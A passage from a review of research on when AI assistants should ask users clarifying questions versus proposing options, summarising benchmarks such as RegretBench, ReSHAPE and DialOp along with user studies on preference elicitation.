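| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With these limits the models kept 86 to 94 per cent of their points, but this understates the loss because they earned about 35 points without asking anything. The last column is a fairer measure of each limit's effect. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points per unit of attention cost. A limit of three is therefore better for a user who would give up more than 1.8 points to avoid one unit, and no limit is better for a more patient user.

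These savings also depend on what counts as a question. Conversations contained more than three policy-required exchanges on average, and adding one unit of attention cost for each reduces the saving under a one-question limit from 73 to 38 per cent. Models can also rank differently by attention cost than by number of questions. Under every limit, GPT-4.1 asked more questions than Grok-4.3 but had a lower attention cost, because its questions scored better. However, the judging model, like GPT-4.1, comes from OpenAI, and it favoured the readability of OpenAI models' questions slightly more than human annotators did. Zhang and colleagues therefore don't consider such reversals established.

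Models that asked more questions did not necessarily gain more from them. On phone support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Across all four tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Grok-4.6 gained more than seven points per unit of attention cost, and no other model gained more than 3.3.

A value-of-information calculation did not help the models choose within a limit. With three GPT models, Zhang and colleagues' version of the calculation scored 4.6 points lower than an ordinary limit for the same demand on the user's attention. Their version measured only how much an answer would reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the user's meaning, so this is weak evidence against the full calculation.

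A record of the user's earlier answers helped more. The model checked each question against it before asking, which cut attention cost by a further 13 per cent with little loss of reward. This also led to a new mistake in the shopping task, where the model treated the options listed on a product page as the shopper's own preferences. A list of available waist sizes, for example, doesn't show which size the shopper wears. When three models had to give a proper reason for dropping a question, their shopping scores rose by 5.2 points.

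Attention cost does not account for questions an assistant should have asked but didn't. Each shopper had about seven hidden requirements, and even assistants without a limit learned only 31 per cent of them. For this task, asking too few useful questions was therefore a bigger problem than asking too many questions.

### When a question benefits the user directly

All these measures count a question as a burden on the user, which the answer may or may not justify. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that people can also like an assistant better when it asks questions. They recruited 180 people online for an experiment on everyday decisions such as choosing a flat, a smart lock or an overnight trip to New York. Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week,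 but the participant could prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

The assistant first asked half of the participants two multiple-choice questions about these preferences and followed their answers in its recommendation. It gave the other half a recommendation immediately, picking the preferences at random. Everyone saw three recommendations of about 200 words, two of which broke one of the requirements, for instance by planning to install the lock in two weeks.

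| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Feeling that it understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Usefulness of the recommendation (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Seconds spent reviewing a recommendation | 55 | 81 |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 52% | 39% |

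The difference in usefulness could easily be due to chance, but the others are statistically significant. Few participants thought the questions took much effort, and the average rating was 2.8 out of 7. Asking questions therefore improved the user's experience overall, at least when there were only two and they were short and relevant. A formula that penalizes every question would not capture this benefit.

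The experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from being asked questions, because the participants who answered them also received recommendations that fitted their preferences better. They asked for a change because of taste after 11 per cent of recommendations, compared with 19 per cent in the other group. A third group given equally suitable recommendations without questions would have separated the two effects. The usefulness ratings barely differed, so the exchange itself may have contributed to the satisfaction, but this is a guess.

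Saving time by checking less did participants no harm when the recommendation was correct, but more of them accepted faulty recommendations. Among those who had answered questions, 60 per cent accepted a recommendation when the mistake was in the part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was in the other part. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people regard a matter as settled once they have discussed it with the assistant.

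This complicates the earlier comparison between asking first and acting, then letting the user correct mistakes, because that comparison assumed users notice a constant share of mistakes. If asking makes users less watchful, they are less likely to catch the assistant's other mistakes, which offsets part of the value of the answer. An assistant can reduce this loss by checking the fixed requirements itself, especially on the topics it has asked about.

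### Putting quality and cost into one score

Long before language models, researchers had to weigh success against effort when comparing spoken dialogue systems that gave out information such as train times. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) combined task success with the efficiency and quality of the dialogue in a single measure of performance. According to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), the method sets the weights by estimating how strongly each of the three predicts users' satisfaction ratings. If completing the task predicted a rating two points higher and each extra turn predicted a rating 0.1 lower, one success would be worth twenty turns.

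Users' satisfaction ratings are a better guide to how much a turn burdens them than a designer's guess, but only if satisfaction measures the right thing. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the more satisfied group also accepted more faulty recommendations. Walker and colleagues' *PARADISE* had noted a different limitation. Its measure of success gave no extra credit for better solutions, such as an express train instead of a local one, even though finding them might take more demanding dialogues.

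Imai and colleagues score quality on a scale instead. A language model grades the finished work from 1 to 5, and a session's productivity is

z(quality) − z(cost)

where z is the number of standard deviations above the average for that task, and cost is the token formula above. They applied it to 184 sessions in which people worked with an AI agent on travel plans, data tables or reviews of research, and to 42 in which students analysed a dataset with a chatbot. Among the travel plans with the highest grade, the cheapest took 854 weighted tokens and the most expensive 60,324, about 70 times as many. Imai and colleagues call the cheap ones productive successes and the expensive ones costly successes.

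Longer sessions went with better work on some tasks and worse work on others. The correlation between a session's cost and the quality of the work was 0.55 for research reviews, 0.27 for travel plans, and −0.48 for the students' analyses, where long sessions may have been a sign of trouble. Applying the same penalty per token to every task would therefore treat useful discussion and fruitless debugging alike.

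People's ratings also only partly reflected how much a session demanded of them. When two sessions were of equal quality, users of the AI agent were somewhat less satisfied with the more demanding one, but they did not rate its outcome lower. The students were more confident in results that had demanded more of them, perhaps because they had put more work into them. The weights in Walker and colleagues' method could therefore depend heavily on which question the researchers asked users.

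The most productive quarter of sessions differed from the least productive mainly in whether the assistant or the user clarified what the user meant. Assistants asked probing questions in 44 per cent of their turns in the productive sessions and 27 per cent in the others. Users corrected misunderstandings 0.2 times per productive session, compared with 0.8 times in the others. Both groups averaged 1.8 probing questions per session, however, so the share was higher in the productive sessions because they were shorter, and the score favours short sessions by definition. The higher share is therefore weak evidence for Imai and colleagues' conclusion that assistants should ask early. Better evidence is that assistants also probed more often in the first third of productive sessions, though easier requests could also explain this.

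The formula also implicitly treats a typical difference in cost as equal in value to a typical difference in quality, because it subtracts one standardised number from the other. A few very long sessions in the sample would widen the spread of costs and so reduce the effect of each token on the score. Rankings of sessions by productivity were fairly stable when Imai and colleagues measured cost by counting turns or only the user's tokens instead, with correlations of at least 0.70. That is enough for broad conclusions about groups of sessions, but many pairs of sessions could still change places.

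### RegretBench: how much value did the assistant lose?

Even with an agreed price, a score of 0.6 could be excellent on a hard request and poor on an easy one. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, deal with this by comparing an assistant's score with what a good strategy would have achieved on the same request. Their benchmark, RegretBench, consists of ambiguous requests such as a question about the actors in the film *Red Dust*, a title that several films share. Each request comes with a list of possible meanings. The benchmark picks one as the hidden intent, and a simulated user answers the assistant's questions accordingly. The assistant can ask up to five times before it has to answer, and its reward is

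success − token cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the assistant identifies the intended meaning and 0 if not. The token cost is proportional to the number of tokens the assistant uses. Penalties apply to questions that don't separate the possible meanings, questions asked after the meaning is clear, unhelpful replies from the user, and failure to answer in time.

Regret is the reward of a reference planner minus the reward of the assistant. The planner is a program that is given the list of meanings and the questions that distinguish them. Normalised regret is regret divided by the difference between the planner's reward and the reward of the best immediate answer. A value of 0 means the assistant did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did only as well as the best immediate answer.

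Several models with nearly the same success rate had very different rewards:

| Model | Success | Questions | Token cost | Penalties | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.839 | 1.4 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.793 | 1.2 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 0.799 | 1.4 | 0.178 | 0.054 | 0.567 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.795 | 2.1 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 |
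| K2-Think V2 | 0.745 | 4.1 | 4.584 | 0.476 | −4.236 |

GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout each found the right meaning about 80 per cent of the time, but Llama 4 Scout asked nearly twice as many questions as GPT-4.1 and lost a third of the reward. K2-Think V2 asked about three times as many questions as GPT-4.1 and used forty times as many tokens, so most of its loss came from tokens per turn rather than the number of turns.

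The ranking of the models in the first two rows depends on how heavily the score penalizes tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeds more often and GPT-4.1 uses fewer tokens, and they tie at the benchmark's penalty. If the models' behavior stayed the same, halving the penalty would put Gemini ahead by 0.728 to 0.715, and doubling it would put GPT-4.1 ahead by 0.545 to 0.519. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that different uses call for different trade-offs, and that extra confirmation may be worth having when the stakes are high.

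The result also depends on how clearly the user answers. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had almost the same reward, about 0.565, with a simulated user who answered clearly. When the user was vague, Qwen fell to 0.433 and Llama only to 0.529. Llama also asked more questions with clear users, which looked wasteful there, but the same habit may have helped it with vague ones.

The most relevant test for a decision-support assistant is product search, where the hidden intent is a product that suits the user. Llama 4 Maverick had the best reward, 0.470, but its normalised regret was 0.99, so it did about as well by asking questions as it would have with the best immediate answer. Qwen 3.5 Flash had a normalised regret of 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01, so both would have done better to give that answer without asking anything. These models could find out which film a user meant, but their questions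 about products did not improve their answers enough to justify the extra turns.

Regret adds fairly little to the overall comparison. For all but one of the models on the factual questions, it is almost exactly 1 minus the reward, which implies that the planner earns nearly the maximum reward. Normalised regret is more informative because it shows whether asking was worthwhile. RegretBench also applies no penalty for the user's replies. An assistant that wrote "Describe your ideal holiday in detail" would be penalised for six words, however long the user spent on the answer.

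### Asking now for later use

A question that isn't worth asking for one decision may be worth asking for several, if the assistant remembers the answer. Suppose the assistant in the flight example will also choose seats on later trips, and knowing whether the user prefers a window or an aisle is worth 0.3 points each time. If asking costs 1 point, the answer has to be useful at least four times. If there is always an 80 per cent chance of another trip on which the preference still holds, the assistant can expect 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 uses, worth 1.2 points, and should ask. If the chance is 70 per cent, it can expect only 2.3 uses, worth 0.7 points, and should not.

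In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) define the value of an asking policy as its expected usefulness on future tasks minus the cost of the questions. Their benchmark tests whether assistants ask questions that will help with later tasks. It has 20 invented users with a total of 284 lasting preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. An assistant first helps each user with about 28 everyday tasks, none of which requires these preferences, and may ask about anything. The user then goes offline and the assistant has to act alone, for example by accepting or declining an invitation to a crowded event.

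Eight language models chose correctly in 15.0 to 23.7 per cent of these later tasks. When they received the relevant preference in advance, they chose correctly in 82.5 to 96.7 per cent. The first scores are low partly because Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that a model usually failed without the preference. The models also hardly improved when they could have asked, which is more informative than the low scores. Even when told that they could ask about lasting preferences, most asked almost nothing, and the best model chose correctly in 32.0 per cent of tasks.

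Requiring the models to ask one question per task did not solve the problem either. Seven of the eight complied, but only 6 to 10 per cent of their questions concerned a preference that mattered later. On average, the assistant asked about 25 questions and learned one or two of the roughly 14 preferences it would need. The tasks gave few clues about which preferences would matter, so the models were largely guessing. Wu and colleagues report the number of questions separately and don't deduct points for them, so an assistant could improve its score by pestering the user.

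Future use can also justify questions that people would rather not answer. If the chance of another trip in the seat example rises to 95 per cent, the assistant can expect 19 uses, and an answer worth only 0.06 points each time is enough to justify the question. For an assistant that expects to serve someone for years, this reasoning could justify almost any question about their health, money or family. Wu and colleagues warn that a system trained to gather preferences might ask intrusive questions and keep the answers longer than users expect. They recommend that users control what an assistant stores and be able to change or delete it. These controls limit what happens to an answer, but the user is still asked the question. If the burden of a question is measured in words or seconds, an intrusive question would count the same as one about seats.

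## Should the assistant ask about preferences or show options?

An assistant can ask users what they want, or show them something and learn from their reaction. These are the main ways to do each:

| Move | Example | What the assistant learns | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What do you look for in a restaurant?" | Which concerns come to the user's mind | Recall their preferences and put them into words |
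| Yes/no question | "Do you want vegetarian food?" | Whether the user has one particular preference | Know the answer without seeing the options |
| Comparison | "Would you rather eat here or there?" | Which advantage the user values more | Read two options and weigh them |
| Single proposal | "How about this plan?" | Whether the whole plan is good enough | Read one option and judge it |

Questions usually concern one preference at a time, but decisions often depend on how much of one thing the user would give up for another. Suppose a traveller likes restaurants to be cheap and well rated. If the assistant asks about each preference separately, she says yes to both, and it still can't choose between a place rated 3.8 at $50 a meal and one rated 3.4 at $25. If it shows her both places and she picks the cheaper one, the extra 0.4 rating points are worth less than $25 to her. If she would still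 pay $50 for the better place when the other costs $45, they are worth more than $5. The two choices show that she values a tenth of a point at between $1.25 and $6.25, a range she probably could not have given if asked.

A user's reaction to a single proposal is harder to interpret than an answer to a question, because the user judges everything in the proposal at once. Someone who rejects a three-day plan may dislike the hotel, the price or one restaurant, and unless they explain, the assistant can only guess which. But if the user likes the plan, the conversation is over, whereas after asking a question the assistant still has to find an option and present it.

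### What people can put into words

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested how much a language model can learn about people by asking them questions. In their approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), the model writes each new question based on the answers so far, rather than following a fixed questionnaire.

In one study, 388 people took part in three tasks. GPT-4 had to predict which online articles a person would want to read, when that person thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text the person would accept as email addresses. It asked some participants open questions and others yes/no questions. It showed a third group cases it had invented, such as an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine", and asked them to judge each one. After five minutes, the participants judged a set of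 new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from the transcript. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and in the article task some labelled existing articles instead.

Yes/no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in all three tasks, although the difference in the bread task could be due to chance. Open questions did particularly well in the article task, where they clearly beat labelling existing articles. In the email task, only the invented examples, out of the three GATE methods, clearly beat having no interaction. Participants generally found these exchanges less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to answer yes or no or judge an example.

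The best method probably differed because people know some of their preferences better than others. Most can name their hobbies, but few have a rule for email addresses. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. In the article task, they rated their coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

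GATE therefore supports asking when users can describe what they want and showing examples when they can't. However, participants judged one case at a time, so they didn't have to make the trade-offs that a traveller makes when choosing a flight. Someone who likes tennis articles, for example, can accept all of them.

### Preferences that form when people see the options

*Constructive consumer choice processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) argues that consumers often have no well-defined preferences to report. People can process only so much information, so they build their preferences as they choose, in ways that depend on the task. A user who has never thought about hotel locations will probably still answer a question about them, but may make up the answer on the spot. Payne and colleagues therefore want a "building code" for measuring preferences, a set of guidelines to help people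 avoid common faults as they construct an answer.

Example-critiquing is one way to help people build preferences. It is an established method of product search that Viappiani and colleagues set out to improve. The user states a preference or two, and the program shows some options. The user criticises them, and the program searches again, penalising options with the same faults.

Their example of a student looking for cheap housing shows why the program has to remember these criticisms. The program first shows her a furnished room for 400 francs. She objects to the furniture, so it shows her an unfurnished apartment for 600 francs, 14 minutes from the university, but she wants to be within ten minutes. A program that remembers only her latest criticism then offers an apartment seven minutes away for 800 francs. When she objects to the price, it goes back to the one for 600, and the cycle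 repeats. A program that remembers all her criticisms finds a studio five minutes away for 600 francs, which suits her best.

As in Viappiani and colleagues' computer-store example, the best matches rarely bring new preferences to mind. Their program therefore also shows suggestions, which would become the best match if the user had a preference she has not mentioned. In the housing example, suppose the program knows only that the student wants low rent, and gives a 50 per cent chance to her caring about each other attribute. The studio could become the best option because of its type, its distance or its lack of furniture. The program estimates the chances of these at 0.25, 0.10 and 0.25, so the chance of at least one is

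1 − 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.49

This is the highest of the seven homes in the example, so the program would suggest the studio before she had criticised anything.

Viappiani and colleagues tested this with 40 students, who searched real listings with two versions of the program. One showed the six best matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Afterwards, the students read all 100 listings to find their true favourite. Of those who started with matches only, 45 per cent had found it in their first search, compared with 72 per cent of those who started with suggestions. When the groups swapped versions, the first group's success rate rose to 80 per cent and the second group's fell to 67 per cent. Students needed an average of 4.2 rounds with suggestions and 5.9 without. The experiment shows that it matters which options an assistant displays, but it does not show that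 displaying options beats asking, because neither version asked questions.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to help simulated users find out what they want. Each simulated user has a hidden tree of wishes, from general to specific. It might start out wanting a poem about an animal, with a pet and then a cat as wishes it has yet to discover. The user can state a wish only after discovering it, which happens when the assistant produces something that satisfies the wish or asks about it directly. Near misses also help, so a few drafts about other pets may lead the user to think of a cat. Until then, an open question like "What kind of pet?" gets only a vague answer. In training, the assistant earns a point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to one point if its message is too long.

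Kim and colleagues first instructed two small models to help users discover what they wanted. Llama 3.1 8B mainly asked clarifying questions, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6 to 40.0. Qwen3 8B offered concrete options, and its discovery score in creative writing rose from 35.2 to 39.0. After training, Qwen3 8B scored 45.2 and switched between offering several options and developing one. A version that mostly offered alternatives scored only 34.9, because users also discover more specific wishes as the assistant refines a draft.

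Kim and colleagues built the simulated users to be unable to answer broad questions, so these scores are not evidence that people can't answer them. Their study of 75 people is more relevant, but the three versions' ratings were close. Participants wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used a trained model, 84 per cent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the original and 72 per cent for the instructed one. If the groups were equal in size, that is 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25. Some participants felt that the instructed model "wasted time" before it started writing, while others found the trained model's options "overwhelming".

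### ReSHAPE: asking and showing on the same budget

The most direct comparison is ReSHAPE, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from existing travel-planning tasks. It has 88 travel cases, each with a written request that is stricter than the user really is. For example, the request may specify restaurants rated at least 3.8, although the user would also accept a rating of at least 3.3 if meals average under $30. The assistant's job is to revise the conditions in the request before a separate planning program searches for a trip that meets them. It can change a condition or write a trade-off of the form

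cᵢ or (cᵢ⁻ and cⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the original condition, cᵢ⁻ is a looser version of it, and cⱼ is what the user gets in return, in this case cheap meals.

A simulated user judges plans by a hidden utility U. This adds up how far a plan exceeds or falls short of the user's expectations on six preferences, weighted by importance, and subtracts a penalty for going over budget. The user accepts a plan if it meets one non-negotiable condition and

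U(plan) ≥ U(best plan the original request allows) − 0.05

The assistant has a feedback budget of 10 units, and spends one on each answer to a question or reaction to a plan.

Zhang and colleagues score the revised conditions by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the plans they allow that the user would accept, and recall is the share of all acceptable plans that they allow. Both count a plan for more the further its utility is from the threshold, so borderline plans matter little. The two combine into

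F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 3.6 Flash used each of four methods on all 88 cases. The scores below are averages on a scale from 0 to 100. Each case has its own F1, so the average F1 can't be calculated from the other two columns.

| Conditions given to the planner | Precision | Recall | F1 | Acceptable plan found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 12.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 12% |
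| After asking about preferences | 14.7 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 22% |
| After revising without the user | 6.9 | 22.9 | 3.5 | 19% |
| After showing one plan at a time | 14.2 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 35% |
| After showing pairs to test a trade-off | 14.6 | 28.6 | 12.3 | 26% |
| True trade-off | 26.5 | 53.8 | 21.5 | 55% |

Showing one plan at a time also beat asking about preferences when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the assistant. The F1 score was 13.8 with showing and 2.6 with asking, and the planner found an acceptable plan in 39 per cent of cases with showing, compared with 14 per cent with asking.

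One case shows why the questions helped so little. Two people want to go from Newark to Savannah for three days on $1,400, and the request limits restaurants to two types of cuisine on average. The simulated user cares little about the number of cuisines but a lot about the price of meals. With the asking method, the assistant used all ten units on questions, learned among other things that the user preferred fewer cuisines, and left the conditions unchanged. The answer was true, but it did not reveal how easily the user would give up that preference. With the showing method, the user accepted a plan whose restaurants averaged three cuisines, and the assistant relaxed the limit. By the end, its conditions allowed 19,301 plans that the user would accept, compared with seven under the original request, but also 28,119 that the user would reject.

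The experiment's rules put asking at a disadvantage. The assistant could ask only about the direction or importance of a preference, one attribute at a time. It could not ask, "Would you accept more cuisines if the meals were cheaper?" The experiment therefore shows that looking at plans worked better than answering narrow questions, and a direct question about the trade-off might have done much better. Viappiani and colleagues point out that people find such questions hard, but the assistant could still have learned what to look for from a rough answer.

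The budget also favoured showing plans, because it counted an answer about cuisines the same as a reaction to a complete three-day plan, which takes a real user much longer to read. This probably doesn't reverse the result, though. After the user had reacted to one plan, the planner succeeded in around 24 per cent of cases, about twice as often as with the original request and slightly more than the 22 per cent it reached after up to ten questions. Reacting to one plan could therefore take several times as long as answering one question and still be the better use of the user's time.

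The larger weakness of showing single plans is that the assistant mostly loosened conditions without learning what the user wanted in return. Only 9 per cent of these runs ended with a trade-off between two things the user cared about, compared with 32 per cent of the runs that showed pairs. Precision was about half that of the true trade-off, so the planner had many bad plans to choose from. After about four plans, recall kept rising but the planner did not succeed more often.

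Showing pairs of plans worked well when the assistant guessed a sensible trade-off to test. It ended up with a sensible trade-off in 28 of the 88 cases, and in those its F1 was 20.1, close to the 23.7 achieved with the true trade-off. In the other 60 cases, showing pairs did worse than showing single plans. It is unclear which method leads to better trips, because pairs beat single plans by 40 per cent to 34 when GPT-6 Luna was the planner.

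Showing plans alone also did not lead to better trips than letting the model choose when to ask and when to show. When Zhang and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash in three ordinary agent programs and let it mix questions and plans, the planner found an acceptable trip in 31 to 36 per cent of cases, about the same as the 35 per cent for showing alone. Across all 14 combinations of model and program, agents showed plans in only a tenth of their actions. Agents that showed more plans outside the request recovered many more acceptable ones, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but stronger models may be better at both.

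### When the options change what people want

ReSHAPE's simulated user can't say which plans it would accept, but its tastes never change. In the Savannah case, the assistant showed a series of plans that went further over budget, raising the limit step by step from $1,400 to $1,538, and the simulated user judged each one against the same threshold. A real traveller might instead compare each plan with the last one they accepted, and end up agreeing to a price they would have refused at the start. The simulation leaves out this risk.

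Any assistant that helps users work out what they want faces some version of this problem. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova et al., 2026) describes it for a system that turns vague criteria such as "originality" into something a program can measure. Users may not notice which distinctions matter to them until they see their description applied to real examples, so they need suggestions. But too much guidance can steer them towards particular criteria.

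Carlson and Bond (2006) note that seemingly trivial differences in context can change the preferences people report. Their remedy is to let people look through a list before they choose. A travel assistant could similarly show the full range of prices and ratings before making a recommendation.

A user can change their mind without having been manipulated. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that constructing a preference is not irrational in itself. When the options are unfamiliar, the context of a choice may contain relevant information, though critics usually assume it doesn't. A traveller who sees that most hotels in a city cost $200 has a good reason to raise a budget of $120, but raising it would be a mistake if the assistant had left out the cheap hotels.

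The studies in this section offer only indirect evidence about how often steering happens. In the study by Viappiani and colleagues, students chose homes that cost 7 per cent more on average when they saw suggestions, which the researchers take as a sign of greater satisfaction. It could also mean that the suggestions led them to spend more. But in the first round, students with suggestions chose cheaper homes than those without, averaging 527 francs compared with 587, so the suggestions did not consistently push students towards higher rents.

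Li and colleagues tested for an effect by comparing the final judgments of people who had talked to GPT-4 and people who had only written a paragraph. Similar shares of both groups said yes to each test case. GPT-4 therefore probably did not push people strongly in one direction, but the comparison would not detect changes that went in opposite directions for different people.

Kim and colleagues read all 75 of their conversations and found a genuine reversal of preference in only four. However, an assistant could steer a person gradually without that person ever reversing a stated preference. The study's simulated users cannot reveal steering either, because the assistant can only uncover wishes that are already in the hidden tree. A direct test would randomly vary which options people see first, let everyone look through all the options afterwards, and check whether their final choices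 still depended on the order.

Following the user's lead has risks too, because people overlook things. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) studies an assistant that helps people think through major life decisions. The assistant tracks how much they say about their feelings, practical constraints and past experience, and normally steers them towards whichever they have neglected. The researchers had it stop when it would otherwise have steered the user, describe the pattern, and ask whether the user recognised it, what might explain it and what to discuss next.

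In 232 such moments with 62 people, the most common explanation, at 28 per cent, was that the person had deliberately focused on what mattered most. In 20 per cent, people attributed the pattern to a personal tendency, such as rationalising emotions instead of facing them. In 7 per cent they could not say why, and in 4 per cent they disputed the pattern. People gave different explanations even when the assistant's records of their conversations looked the same. Similarly, a travel assistant may struggle to tell whether someone who talks only about price has decided that nothing else matters or has not thought about the neighbourhood. The assistant can point out the gap and ask about it before changing the subject. However, people's explanations of their own behaviour may be wrong. Three extra questions are also easier to justify for a career change than for a restaurant booking.

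### When to use each move

The choice between asking and showing depends largely on whether the user can answer without seeing the options. In the earlier flight example, a truthful answer about time or price was worth 2.4 points. If only a share *s* of users can answer, and the rest say they don't know, the question is worth 2.4*s*. Showing both flights is worth the full 2.4, provided users recognise the better one when they see it. If the question costs the user 0.5 points of effort and reading about two flights costs 1, asking is better when

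2.4s − 0.5 > 2.4 − 1

which means that at least 79 per cent of users can answer. If the options are longer and cost 2 points to read, asking is better as soon as 38 per cent can answer.

Yes/no questions therefore suit dates, allergies and other firm requirements, which people know in advance and which rule out many plans at once. An assistant that doesn't ask about allergies first could waste someone's time with a three-day plan in which they can't eat at any of the restaurants. Open questions are better when users know the subject well but the assistant can't guess what concerns them, as with the reading interests in GATE. Someone planning their first trip to a place may have little to say, and a few varied examples would help more.

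A comparison is most useful when the assistant knows that the user cares about two things but not how much of one they would trade for the other. The assistant needs a plausible trade-off to test, and ReSHAPE's assistants often failed to find one. A single proposal makes sense when it is likely to end the conversation, or when the user can easily say what is wrong with it and have it changed. If the assistant suspects that the request is too strict, it should show a plan outside the request early on. ReSHAPE's results suggest that once the user has accepted a few such plans, the assistant should stop loosening the conditions and work out which plans to exclude.

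## How did language models compare with pairs of people?

Two people planning a trip together switch between asking questions and making proposals without calculating the value of either. Lin and colleagues tested how well people do this, and how well a language model does it in their place, in an experiment published in 2023 and extended in 2024. The only model they tested was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, so the results are now dated. They still matter because people and the model worked on exactly the same problems, and because it takes some care to tell how much of the model's failure was due to poor communication.

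### Three games

The travel task with 39 sites, which Lin and colleagues call Planning, is one of three games in a collection called DialOp. The other two are Assignment and Mediation.

In Assignment, two conference organisers match eight reviewers with eight papers. A table of 64 cells gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well each reviewer fits each paper, but each organiser sees each cell with probability 0.4. On average, each organiser sees about 26 cells, the two together see about 41, and neither sees the other 23. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to match the reviewers with the papers.

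The players can't compare numbers directly, because the program multiplies each player's scores by that player's own random factor. For the same fit of 80, one player might see 160 and the other 560. Instead, they have to say things like "Alice is much better than Bob for this paper". Lin and colleagues also discarded any table on which talking would have helped too little. In the tables they kept, the best assignment based on both players' cells is worth at least 1.25 times what either player could achieve alone, so a player who ignored their partner would get at most 0.8 of the maximum.

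In Planning, the traveller has ten preferences and the plan has three sites. The program gives the sites new locations and features for every game, so knowing one city doesn't help in the next. The assistant can propose a full or partial plan. The traveller then sees how many points the proposal gains or loses for each site, for travel and for the budget. The assistant doesn't see these points and has to rely on what the traveller says about them.

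In Mediation, two travellers want to fly from different cities and arrive at about the same time. They can talk only to the assistant. Each has a three-day calendar of meetings and 30 possible flights, which makes 900 combinations of flights. The assistant sees all the flights and the travellers' work meetings, but not their private appointments or how important any meeting is, on a scale from 1 to 10. The decision score is lower when the flights cost more, clash with more important meetings, or arrive further apart.

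In Planning and Mediation, the worst possible decision scores 0 and the best scores 1. In Assignment, the score is the assignment's value as a share of the best assignment's value, which makes bad results look better. A random pair is worth about 50 points on average and no pair can be worth more than 100, so a random assignment gets more than half the maximum score.

### How people played

Lin and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and annotators employed by Microsoft. The Mechanical Turk workers first had to pass a screening survey, and those who played well were invited back. They could earn a bonus of up to $2, depending on how close they came to the best possible decision.

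The result was 409 conversations with 5,253 messages, though the counts for the three games add up to 410. Conversations averaged 12.8 messages and 141.8 words.

| Game | Conversations | Messages | Proposals | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 134 | 18.4 | 1.7 | 8 min 9 s |
| Planning | 114 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 10 min 56 s |
| Mediation | 162 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 7 min 15 s |

Pairs of people scored about 90 per cent of the maximum in Assignment and Planning, and nearly 100 per cent in Mediation. Longer games tended to have slightly higher scores, but many pairs reached the maximum in less than five minutes.

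In some conversations the user volunteered most of the information, while in others the assistant asked for it. Some pairs built a plan one piece at a time, and some revised earlier choices. In Planning, the traveller usually wrote more than the assistant, partly to comment on proposals.

One traveller in Planning began by asking for a concert. The assistant had none, but mentioned a grill with live music and asked about the budget. The traveller wanted to spend less than $40, so the assistant suggested a bar with live music for $30, worked out that $10 was left, and asked about food. It then described the two remaining options, a cheap restaurant far away and a closer one that would take the total $10 over budget, and let the traveller decide. The traveller chose the cheap one and asked for a park suitable for children, which the assistant added to complete the plan.

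Because the assistant had already looked at the remaining options, it was able to ask about the one case in which the traveller's dislike of travelling conflicted with the budget. It never asked how strong that dislike was or how firm the budget was.

In one game of Assignment, the players had found good reviewers for most of the papers and had three reviewers left. Each asked whether the other had seen a decent score for any of the three. Neither had, so one proposed what they called a gamble. This was sensible because a cell that neither player has seen is worth 50 on average, which is more than any cell that either knows is worth less than 50. Hearing that the partner has nothing good to offer can therefore be as useful as hearing about a good match. Other pairs told each other everything they could see and decided at the end, so their conversations were very long.

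In one game of Mediation, the assistant first offered the two travellers flights for $1,367 and $629, both of which clashed with meetings. One traveller said their meeting was very important but they might reconsider if it meant arriving at the same time as their friend. The other called the $629 flight expensive and suggested missing part of a different meeting. The assistant then found each of them a $50 flight the evening before. The second traveller had a fairly important meeting then too, but thought it might be worth missing for that price and to arrive closer to their friend's arrival time. Neither traveller had said at the start that they would give up a meeting for a cheap flight.

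### GPT-3 with itself

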